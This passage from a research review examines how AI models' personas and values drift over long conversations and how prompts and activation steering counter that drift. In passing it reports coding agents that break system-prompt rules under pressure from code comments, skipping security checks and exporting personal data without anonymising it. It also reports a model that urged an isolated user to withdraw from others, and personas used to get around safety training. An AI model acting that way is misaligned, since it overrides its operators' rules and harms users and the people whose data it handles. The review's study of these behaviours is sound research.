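| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The researchers also measured how much closer the answers came to those of the user's party. By that measure, models moved eight times as far for the Republican user as for the Democratic user.

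Much of this difference again seems to arise because the share of answers closer to Democrats' had less room to rise than to fall. It could rise by at most 23 to 30 percentage points, and it rose by 10 to 17. It could fall by at most 70 to 77 points, and it fell by 28 to 62. Using the midpoint of each range, the share moved about half of the possible distance when it rose and about three fifths when it fell.

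Törnberg and Schimmel also attribute the asymmetry to a ceiling rather than to models resisting conservative cues. They note that the models furthest left at baseline moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80. This is weak support because there were only six models and each model's shift is measured from its baseline, so the correlation would have been perfect if all six had ended up in the same place.

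The researchers' more surprising claim is that the models' default left-wing answers are already partly tailored to a presumed user. When asked who was probably asking the questions, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 per cent of replies. Introducing the user as a university researcher hardly changed the answers, as one would expect if the models were already tailoring them to a researcher.

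But a model that has to guess what an unknown user wants to hear may just give its usual answer. Another test also suggests that the models' lean has little to do with assuming the user is an academic. On the 30 most partisan questions, the researchers introduced the user as a student, an "ordinary American" or a retiree who had received the survey in the mail. The student made almost no difference. The other two moved the answers about 0.03 to the right, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the models leaned left mainly because they assumed the user was an academic, their answers should have moved further right for the retiree, unless they assumed he was left-wing too.

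The large effect of a stated identity is much better established, and it complicates any measure of steerability that starts from a default. Suppose the model in the invented example starts at 40 instead of 70 because the user has mentioned that she is a conservative. If the personas still take it to 95 and 15, it now moves 55 points to the left and 25 to the right. Measured by displacement, the model now looks easier to steer left than right, although its steered answers are the same as before.

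## Personas over a hundred rounds of conversation

Most of the tests so far scored a model's first answer under a profile. The shopkeeper's daughter might talk to an assistant for a whole evening, and by the end it may sound less like the third-generation shopkeeper she asked for. This is drift, a change in the values or persona a model expresses while the profile stays the same. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) measured drift over more than 100 rounds, each consisting of a user message and a reply. Only about one in 10,000 conversations in WildChat is that long.

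### One dialogue, ten test points

The researchers gave the personas of eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, to seven models ranging from a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The persona stayed in the system prompt throughout. In one kind of dialogue, the user interviewed the character, asking about its favourite book, for example. In the other, the user made requests taken from real chatbot conversations, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or help planning a four-day trip to Lyon.

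Holding a new 100-round conversation for every test question would cost far too much. Luz de Araujo and colleagues instead generated each dialogue once and cut it at ten evenly spaced points. With $t$ rounds and $n$ cuts, the prefixes have

$$k_i=\left\lfloor\frac{i\,t}{n-1}\right\rfloor\quad\text{rounds, for } i=0,1,\dots,n-1.$$

The researchers took prefixes of 0, 11, 22, 34 rounds and so on from a 102-round dialogue, up to its full length. They placed each prefix before each test question and recorded the answer without adding it to the dialogue. The questions are the same for every prefix, so any change in the scores comes from the history. They also ran everything without a persona, which helps separate the fading of the persona from the general effects of a long conversation.

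The user's messages were fixed in advance, so they don't depend on what the character says. This makes the models easy to compare but the conversations less realistic.

### Back toward the default

| Measure | As the interview gets longer | As the task-focused dialogue gets longer |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in character | Falls | Falls further |
| Personality traits | Move toward the model's own | Move toward the model's own, more strongly |
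| Questions about the character | Answers get worse | Answers get worse, about equally |
| General requests | Answers improve toward the no-persona level | Answers improve, then get worse |
| Precise instructions | No clear trend | Accuracy falls |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Rises toward the no-persona level | Rises toward the no-persona level |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Rises | No comparable rise |

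A judge model produced most of these scores, and its ratings agreed fairly well with one researcher's. Truncation can't explain the decline, because even the longest dialogue, at 110,000 tokens, fitted within the model's context limit.

Personas initially made the models worse at general requests, so part of the improvement in that row comes from the persona's effect fading. Models without a persona also declined later in the task-focused dialogues, which suggests that a long run of unrelated tasks causes some decline by itself.

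The researchers also looked for words that distinguished answers with a persona from those without one. Gemini playing Gaston often used "Magnificent", while Gemini without a persona tended to introduce itself as an AI. As the dialogues went on, the persona's words became rarer and the default ones more common. By the last round, the number of distinguishing patterns had fallen by 41 per cent. The models were therefore partly returning to their usual behaviour rather than becoming incoherent. Larger models lost less of their persona, though even the largest lost some.

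### Eight rounds in 2024 and the attention-decay hypothesis

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had already found drift within eight rounds. They made two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French." At each round they replaced the incoming message with a test question, and a short program scored the answer, for instance by estimating how likely it was to be French. Across 200 conversations, the tested copy followed its own prompt less and less and gradually adopted the other copy's instruction.

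Luz de Araujo and colleagues object that this design mixes the effect of conversation length with the effect of talking to another model. Talking to another model can have a large effect. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. Models paired with copies of themselves settled into recognisably different styles. When different models were paired, they became more alike, but some changed more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 influenced its partners considerably, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

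Li and colleagues suggested that drift comes from attention decay. For each new token, an attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens, in shares that sum to one. If the shares were equal, a 50-token system prompt would get 10 per cent of the attention after 500 tokens and 1 per cent after 5,000. In the head they examined, the prompt's share instead stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped between replies. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which the language model's own text stays close to the directions set by the prompt, while the user's text introduces new ones. They acknowledge that their measurements show only that attention decay and drift occur together.

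Later researchers mostly treat the hypothesis as plausible. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, call their results compatible with it. They also cite a 2026 argument by Patel and colleagues that attention has no mechanism for favouring the relevant task as competing text builds up. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also suggest that a growing dialogue dilutes the persona description. But they found that personas faded faster in task-focused dialogues even after controlling for the number of tokens, so length can't be the whole explanation. Loss of attention to a system prompt also can't explain drift in a model that has no system prompt.

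### Away from the default

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's activations as it answered questions normally and as it played a few hundred characters, including consultants and ghosts. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction called the Assistant Axis, and the model's position along it measures how close the model is to its default persona.

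The models then held conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, without a system prompt. They stayed close to the default in coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing the nature of AI. The pattern held for all three models, regardless of which of three other models played the user. In one conversation, Qwen eventually encouraged an isolated user to withdraw from other people and promised to be with the user forever.

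The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. But a message also reflects the kind of conversation it belongs to, so this doesn't rule out a slower build-up over the conversation.

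The two directions of drift are compatible if the model's behaviour at each turn depends on its training, the system prompt and the recent conversation together. People often ask assistants for checklists and technical explanations, so these requests pull the model toward its default assistant persona, whatever persona it started with. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner life make other characters more likely. A model playing Lestat therefore drifts toward the default as it plans trips to Lyon, while a model given no persona drifts away from it in a conversation that resembles therapy.

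In another of the study's conversations, the user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. At first it consistently gave unethical advice. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. This supports the explanation, but it is only one conversation. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the interviews, where personas faded even though the questions called for answers in character. Post-training may steadily pull the model toward its default, even when a suitable question partly offsets this.

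### Long coding sessions

If technical requests keep a model close to its default, long coding sessions should be safe. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, found that they often are not. Volunteers donated 57 long sessions with coding agents. The researchers copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question and discarded it, leaving the session itself unchanged. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. A judge model scored how much each answer sounded like the usual assistant, from 0 to 3, and the drift gap is

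$$\Delta=\text{score after filler}-\text{score after the session}.$$

One question was about the model's favourite programming language. A model said it had no preferences when asked after filler, but chose Python when asked after the coding session.

The researchers tested 23 models on one session with 1,242 user turns. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 models. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points in the session, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The transcript came from Claude, so most of the models were continuing another model's conversation.

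Drift appeared early and did not build up steadily. It also persisted after compaction, in which a coding tool shortens a long history to make room for more. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of only −0.03. Shuffled text from the session and text from an unrelated session both had about the same effect as the original, but content-free text did not. Again, the content of a long history seems to matter more than its length.

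The size of the effect is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.165 according to their main judge's scores. The average was positive with some of the five judges but not with others, and the pooled estimate was about 1 per cent of the scale. The judges' rankings of which models drifted more were more consistent. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

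These results conflict less with the Assistant Axis study than they seem to, because a model can name a favourite language when asked and still be a good coding assistant. Lu and colleagues measured activations during replies about code, in much shorter conversations, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask models about themselves.

### When the persona leaves the system prompt

A model can also lose its persona because the software stops sending the persona's description. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates an agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else. The software put Paul's description in the system prompt when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. The conversation history remained, including what the model had said as Paul.

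In the reconstruction, automated "heartbeat" messages prompted the agent to check for work before a person wrote to it.

| Paul's description in the system prompt | What came before the test message | Sessions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 |
| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 |
| On the first turn only | A conversation rich in the persona | 0 of 20 |

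A single heartbeat was enough to cause failure, and additional heartbeats did not make failure more likely. Fraile Navarro restored the description for the test message in ten sessions, and this fixed the failure in all of them. The conversation history could therefore sustain the persona for a while, but the system prompt was much more reliable.

The loss can be hard to notice because some of the agents without the description went back to chatting normally when the user corrected them. When asked who was speaking, only 1 of the 18 agents without the description answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that still had it. Fraile Navarro revised the coding of these answers after coders disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar result, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. The experiments covered only one Claude model and one way of deploying it.

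Strictly speaking, this is not drift, because the model no longer had the same profile. But it looks much like drift to the user, so a developer whose persona keeps fading should first check that the system prompt still contains it.

### Character, style and values

Nearly everything in these studies concerns character, voice, identity or format. None of them scored advice on Schwartz's values, and a persona's voice and values can fade separately. The shopkeeper could stop mentioning his grandfather and still advise the daughter to stay. He could also keep mentioning him while telling her to take the job, which would be harder to spot. Measuring how far a model has moved from its default persona doesn't identify its new values either. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon were about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

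Refusals are the best evidence that more than style changes. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but refused after 102 rounds of interview. The persona had evidently lost some of its influence over which requests the model would answer. But developers train models especially hard to refuse such requests, so refusals may return sooner or more completely than a default preference for self-direction over tradition.

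Luz de Araujo and colleagues point out that their method works with any set of test questions, so it could test values directly. Researchers could put value dilemmas after each prefix and compare the answers with those of the same model without a profile. The same test could show whether a written profile that names its values influences the model for longer than a persona that leaves them implicit. The dialogues don't include a user who argues against the profile's values, which would put a different kind of pressure on the model.

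### Reminders, their timing and limits on activations

Training on varied system messages, as with Janus, might make a profile last longer, but the main Janus benchmark scored single answers. Most remedies for drift are applied during the conversation rather than in training. Leins and colleagues compared five of them in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four judge models rated the student's visible symptoms on a clinical questionnaire with total scores from 0 to 54.

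| Intervention | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when drift is detected | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona repeated, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona repeated, when drift is detected | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction tailored to the drift, when detected | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

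The percentages cover the period in which the interventions could have an effect. Some of the decline may have occurred because the conversation moved to topics where symptoms show less, but that would apply to all six conditions.

Repeating the persona or the reminder only after detecting drift had no clear overall advantage over repeating it on a fixed schedule. It also typically used more prompts, four or five per conversation compared with three. A detector can trigger a prompt only after the model has drifted from the persona. A less sensitive trigger might have used fewer prompts.

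The tailored instruction did much better, but it had an advantage because a monitoring model wrote it based on which questionnaire items had changed, and the same questionnaire then measured the result. For a value profile, the equivalent would be a judge that detects a fall in support for tradition from 6 to 3 and instructs the model to give the family's customs more space. This could work well if the judge can measure support for tradition reliably.

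Each intervention applied to only one reply, and its effect wore off quickly. With the whole persona repeated on the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.82 points over intervals with a repetition and fell by an average of 5.19 over intervals without one. The intervals without a repetition include the early drop before any intervention, though.

Ding and colleagues tested a corrective exchange that was meant to last longer. They inserted about 78 tokens once, which reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and showed it a correctly formatted command. Nearly all the models then scored close to the maximum, but some test questions were about preferences, so the reminder partly supplied the expected answers. With other formatting instructions, the exchange raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points, no more than a placebo exchange that did not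 mention the persona. The corrective exchange seems to be a general reset, and it restores the default assistant, not a persona the user chose.

A developer with access to the model's internal computations has more options. Li and colleagues compared three methods at settings that lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by about the same amount. One, which worked much like system prompt strength, did very well in the first round but poorly later, as one would expect if the prompt's influence fades. Repeating the system prompt worked best in later rounds but used up context. The third method, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. At $k=0.5$, a share of 4 per cent becomes 20 per cent. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation.

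When two models talk to each other, each can also lose track of which side it is on. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) relabelled the history for each model to distinguish that model's own words from its partner's. This reduced drift in all three models tested, and human reviewers found no remaining cases of one model echoing the other.

Lu and colleagues limited the activations themselves. Their method, activation capping, leaves the model alone until it moves too far from the default:

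$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0\big).$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer, $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed along the axis. If $\tau$ is 5 and the activation's component along the axis is 3, the formula adds $2v$. If the component is 7, nothing changes. Applying this limit at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get around safety training by nearly 60 per cent, without an overall loss on four capability tests. The researchers seem to have chosen these settings using the same tests, so the results may somewhat overstate the benefit.

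Because this limit holds a model near its default, it could work against a user who asked for the shopkeeper. The model might still play him, as Qwen still played the broker of inside information under the limit, though it steered the user toward ethical alternatives. The same formula could use a value vector for tradition, pushing the model toward tradition only when its answer became less traditional than the profile required. Lu and colleagues tested the limit only along the Assistant Axis.

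## When the user and the system prompt favour opposing values

A persona can fade even when the user never challenges it, and in many conversations the user also favours an opposing value. For example, a bank's system prompt might stress security while a customer who wants to quit a steady job keeps bringing up her independence. Liscio and colleagues staged conversations like this to find out which value the model's responses favour over ten turns.

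### Ten decisions under seven conditions

Five of the ten scenarios set self-direction against security, such as whether to spend savings on a personally meaningful project or keep them in reserve. The other five set universalism against power, such as whether to share useful information with other teams or keep it within one's own team.

In the career scenario, the user has a stable job and asks whether to take an opportunity that is more independent but less financially predictable. This opening message is always the same, and Gemma 4 31B writes the user's later messages. A simulated user who favours security worries about losing health insurance and retirement contributions, while one who favours self-direction complains that the safety of the current job feels like a trap.

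The assistants were Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. In one condition, neither the user nor the assistant had instructions to favour a value. In two more, only the user favoured a value, and the two conditions used opposite values. The remaining four also steered the assistant, either toward the user's value or toward the opposite one. The researchers ran every combination five times.

They compared four ways of steering the assistant. Two were static: a system prompt, and a value vector made from texts labelled with the two values. The other two adapted to the conversation. One of these, adaptive prompting, used a second model to grade the latest reply from −2 to 2. A grade of −1 triggered a mild correction before the next reply, and a grade of −2 triggered a firmer one, with the grader's reasons attached.

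Adaptive activation steering changes the strength of the vector instead. If $p$ measures how far the current activation already points along the steering direction, the strength becomes

$$\alpha'=\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{p}}.$$

At $p=-2$ the vector gets 88 per cent of its full strength, at $p=0$ half, and at $p=2$ only 12 per cent. The adaptive version therefore always steers more weakly than the static one at the same setting, and Liscio and colleagues used the same setting for both. If the adaptive version's text is more fluent, weaker steering could be part of the reason.

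### Average effect and net drift

A linear probe scored each reply. It turns the activations at one layer into ten scores, one for each of Schwartz's values, and the researchers trained it on about 67,000 labelled texts from three datasets. They expressed each score in standard deviations from its average on those texts, then subtracted one value's score from the other's:

$$A_t=z_t^{\text{favoured}}-z_t^{\text{other}}.$$

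The "favoured" value is the one the model leans toward without steering. A reply that is 1.2 standard deviations above average on self-direction and 0.4 below average on security scores 1.6. Before scoring, the researchers ran the finished text through the model again without the steering vector, so the vector could affect the score only through its effect on the text.

Two numbers then summarise a conversation of $T$ turns:

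$$\text{average effect}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t,\qquad \text{net drift}=A_T-A_1.$$

A conversation that scores 2.1 on the first turn and 0.2 on the other nine has the same average effect, 0.39, as one that scores 0.39 on every turn. The net drift is −1.9 in the first conversation and zero in the second, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss that the effect in the first had almost disappeared by the second turn.

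Qwen did nearly this when its system prompt favoured self-direction and the user favoured security. It started at 2.10, dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn, and stayed there. Llama 70B declined more gradually, from 1.13 to 0.40, while Llama 8B held steady between 0.55 and 0.83.

The system prompt's weakening influence can't explain all of Qwen's fall. Qwen's net drift was −1.96 in that condition, but it was −1.18 with the same user and no steering of the assistant, and −0.87 when neither side had a value to promote. The opening message asks for a recommendation, whereas later ones often ask about rent or savings, and a reply about rent may have less to do with independence.

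Net drift can also miss movement during a conversation, because it uses only the first and last turns. If scores moved away from their starting point and then returned to it, net drift would be zero. When both sides pushed Llama 8B toward power, its scores moved toward power for three or four turns under every method. With the static system prompt, they then reversed and were on the universalism side by the seventh turn.

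### Why the default value usually prevailed

By default, all three models preferred self-direction over security and, less strongly, universalism over power. A user who favoured security or power moved the models toward that value. On average, they then preferred power over universalism, but still preferred self-direction over security. Steering the assistant in the same direction as the user had little further effect on Qwen and Llama 8B, though a system prompt did move Llama 70B somewhat further.

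The two opposing conditions, four methods, three models and two trade-offs make 48 cases. In 39 of them the average effect was positive, meaning the value the model favoured by default prevailed. Whether the assistant was steered towards that value or the user favoured it made no consistent difference. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's own bias determines which value prevails.

The count is less striking than it looks, because every case starts on the positive side. Suppose a model's default score is $b$, steering moves it by $s$ and the user moves it by $u$, with the same strength in either direction. The two opposing conditions then give

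$$b+s-u\quad\text{and}\quad b-s+u.$$

These add up to $2b$, which is positive, so at least one of them must be positive, however strong the steering or the user's influence is. On this simple model, at least 24 of the 48 cases would go to the default value, and all 48 would if steering and user cancelled out exactly. The observed 39 would mean that both conditions stayed positive in 15 of the 24 pairs, and that one side was strong enough to overcome the default in the other nine.

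The result is mostly evidence that the two pressures nearly cancelled, leaving the model near where it started. It doesn't show that the default grows stronger under pressure. Either way, developers face much the same practical problem. A bank that wants its adviser to stress security is working against both the model's default and a customer who favours independence. If the bank wants the adviser to stress self-direction, the steering may appear to work while contributing very little.

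### Prompts that fade and vectors that break

The methods differed most when the assistant and the user both pushed toward the value the model did not favour. In this table, a positive net drift means the model moved back toward its default. Each cell lists results for Qwen, Llama 8B and Llama 70B, in that order. A judge model scored coherence from 0 to 100, and unsteered conversations scored about 84 for Qwen and 93 for both Llamas.

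| Method | Toward power: net drift | Toward power: coherence | Toward security: net drift | Toward security: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.41 / 1.15 / 0.94 | 83 / 93 / 93 | −0.09 / 1.25 / 0.89 | 79 / 93 / 93 |
| Adaptive prompting | 0.13 / 0.18 / 0.56 | 78 / 93 / 93 | −0.39 / 1.04 / 0.92 | 81 / 93 / 93 |
| Static vector | −0.98 / −0.13 / −0.44 | 61 / 85 / 92 | −0.06 / −0.48 / −0.14 | 25 / 29 / 79 |
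| Adaptive vector | −0.05 / −0.11 / −0.12 | 79 / 93 / 93 | −0.86 / −0.37 / −0.14 | 46 / 74 / 84 |

With a static system prompt, the model moved back toward its default in five of the six cases, even though the user favoured the same value as the prompt. The text stayed fluent, so nothing in it would have alerted a reader to the shift. Adaptive prompting reduced this movement for power in all three models, and Llama 8B stayed on the power side for all ten turns. It made little difference for security in the Llama models.

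With the vectors, no model moved back overall, but steering toward security often degraded the text. Under the static vector, 74 per cent of Qwen's sentences came from earlier turns, compared with 9 per cent without steering. In a sample conversation where the user favoured independence, Llama 70B's fifth reply got stuck repeating "lack of". Repetition explains part of the vectors' apparent stability, because repeated text gets nearly the same probe score every time. Llama 8B's score normally changed by about 0.40 from one turn to the next, but by only 0.13 when both sides pushed toward security with the static vector.

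The adaptive vector did better in the power cases, where all three models kept the same position and wrote almost as fluently as usual. The user was pushing the same way, which may explain much of this. Still, these cases don't fit the paper's conclusion that stability and fluency trade off.

The collapse doesn't follow the models' default values either. Both Llamas favoured universalism by default, yet when the static vector pushed them toward it, coherence fell to 25 for the smaller model and 68 for the larger, even with the user in agreement. This suggests a problem with the vector or its strength more than resistance from the model. Strength does matter, since when both sides pushed Llama 8B toward security, coherence was 90 at a strength of 3, 29 at 4 and 12 at 5. The average effect was practically the same at 4 and 5.

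### What the probe may be picking up

The probe scores a text that expresses a value higher than one that doesn't 82 to 84 per cent of the time. That is decent, but accuracy varies between values. On texts with graded labels, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the labels was about 0.76 for security but between 0.24 and 0.30 for power, so the universalism and power results rely on a much weaker measure.

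The steering vectors came from the same texts as the probe. If the texts labelled "security" often mention insurance, the vector may push the model to write about insurance, and the probe will count this as security. Rescoring the text without the vector doesn't fix this. The probe also reads the conversation's last activation, which the user's messages can affect. A user who talks about security for ten turns might lower the score somewhat even if the assistant's replies stay the same.

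Another difficulty is that the zero point depends on which training texts were used. A reply scores zero when it is equally far from those texts' average on both values. Comparisons between conditions or turns don't depend on where zero is, but the count of 39 does, because it is based on whether the average score is above zero.

The scores in the sample conversations are only partly reassuring. Two first replies that list things to consider scored 0.02 and 0.04, as they should. But a later reply scored 1.38 toward self-direction, although it endorsed the user's idea of going part-time with her current employer, which many readers would call a compromise. The reply that repeated "lack of" scored 0.87 toward self-direction, the same as a coherent reply at the start of that conversation.

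Liscio and colleagues did not check the probe against human judgements of the conversations, and they acknowledge that their single simulated user may be more consistent than a real person. Qwen's score changed by about one point between consecutive turns even without steering, so small differences in the table, such as an average drift of 0.05 or 0.1 over 25 conversations, are hard to distinguish from noise. The large falls and the broken text are much more reliable findings.

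### Thresholds, cleaner vectors and longer training examples

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, had more success with adaptive steering. Their system prompts told Llama 3.3 70B to be dishonest or dismissive, and their vectors pushed it toward honesty or compassion. One method leaves a token alone if its projection $\rho$ on the steering direction $v$ is above a threshold $m$, and otherwise moves it to a target $s$:

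$$h\leftarrow h+(s-\rho)\,v\quad\text{if }\rho<m.$$

This method resembles Lu and colleagues' limit on the Assistant Axis, except that it moves the activation to a target beyond the threshold. Another method reflects the activation across the threshold, so an activation just below it hardly moves. Applying a constant push also restored compassion, but the text became less coherent over ten turns. Both threshold methods maintained compassion and coherence, with less repetition.

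That is evidence against the claim by Liscio and colleagues that adaptivity only delays the failures of steering. Their adaptive vector still steered slightly when a reply already expressed the value, whereas a threshold can turn steering off completely. But post-training teaches models to be honest and kind, so Herbster and colleagues were steering toward the default. Only the system prompt in their conversations called for dishonesty or coldness. It is not yet known whether a threshold would hold a model at security while a user presses for independence.

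A better vector might also help. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start from the difference between a concept's average activation and the average over all concepts. They then keep only the part of it that lies along directions where texts about the target vary more than texts about other concepts do. With $S$ standing for the spread of a group's activations around the common average, these are the leading eigenvectors of

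$$S_{\text{target}}-r\,\bar S_{\text{others}},$$

where $r$ sets how heavily the method penalises variation that the other concepts share. The researchers tested it by taking about 90 per cent of the examples from a single cluster of topics. The unfiltered vector then pointed mostly at the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, and its score fell by 46 per cent. The filtered vector lost 12 per cent. If subject matter contaminated the vector for security in a similar way, filtering might prevent some of the collapse.

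They also ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B and counted the replies that were both fluent and on the requested concept. The share of such replies fell from 93 to 80 per cent with the filtered vector, from 91 to 71 with a system prompt, and from 36 to 10 with an ordinary difference of averages. The drop with the difference of averages agrees with what Liscio and colleagues saw, but the filtered vector's results show that a constant vector can remain effective over many turns. The test covered only five concepts, none of them a Schwartz value, and the scripted user questions never opposed the requested concept.

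Developers of trained methods can also add earlier conversation turns to the training data. *DIAL* (2026) tested a trained steering method on ten requests in one conversation, and its score had fallen to 0.75 by the tenth, compared with 0.16 for no steering. A second version, trained with one to four unrelated turns before half of the requests, scored between 1.33 and 1.49 on all ten turns. Some of the fading may therefore come from training and tuning these methods on single answers.

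Fading also seems to stop eventually. In *Drift No More?* (2025), drift in rewriting tasks and simulated service conversations levelled off, and reminders of the goal made it settle at a lower level. Qwen's scores look similar, as they stopped falling after the second turn. However, a stable level is only useful if it is close to what the profile specifies.

### Commercial models and coding agents

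Liscio and colleagues' three assistants are open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so stronger models might keep to a profile better. In a single reply, a prompt can usually shift stronger models towards or away from a value. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on dilemmas that set Schwartz's values against each other. It compared replies under prompts that favoured a value, opposed it or stayed neutral. Scores fell in the expected order for 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, and the judge model agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. However, the order of the scores doesn't show how far a model moved, and the tests didn't include a user pushing back.

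The closest test of commercial models under continued pressure uses coding agents. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 tasks in a row with a system prompt rule that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code argued for the other value. In one experiment, the rule was to skip a security check to save time, and the comments argued for security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in all ten runs. When the rule required the check and the comments argued for speed, it rarely broke the rule. A short program detected violations from the code, so this result doesn't depend on a probe or a judge.

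One would expect this asymmetry if defaults matter, but it varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke either rule in that experiment, although it moved toward privacy when comments argued for it. By contrast, Grok Code Fast 1 exported personal data without anonymising it after comments stressed the data's usefulness. Safety training probably makes it harder to get models to weaken security or privacy than to recommend a steady job, so the default may have an unusually strong effect here.

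The source of the pressure also differs. A comment in a file has less authority than the system prompt, so an agent that obeys the comment has clearly made a mistake. A customer who keeps bringing up her independence is telling the adviser what she cares about, and a good adviser would take notice. *Model vs. User* measures which value gets more emphasis, but how much the adviser should defer to her depends on who chose the profile and why.

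*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found little drift in simulations where personas with value profiles from the World Values Survey talked to each other repeatedly. At most 6.4 per cent of any model's personas changed position, though the measure is lenient because it compares the first two conversations with the complete history, which includes those two. But the models often failed to preserve moderate profiles, and many of those personas moved toward the traditional end of the survey's scale. The drift measure does not detect a persona that departs from its profile in the first conversation and then stays the same.
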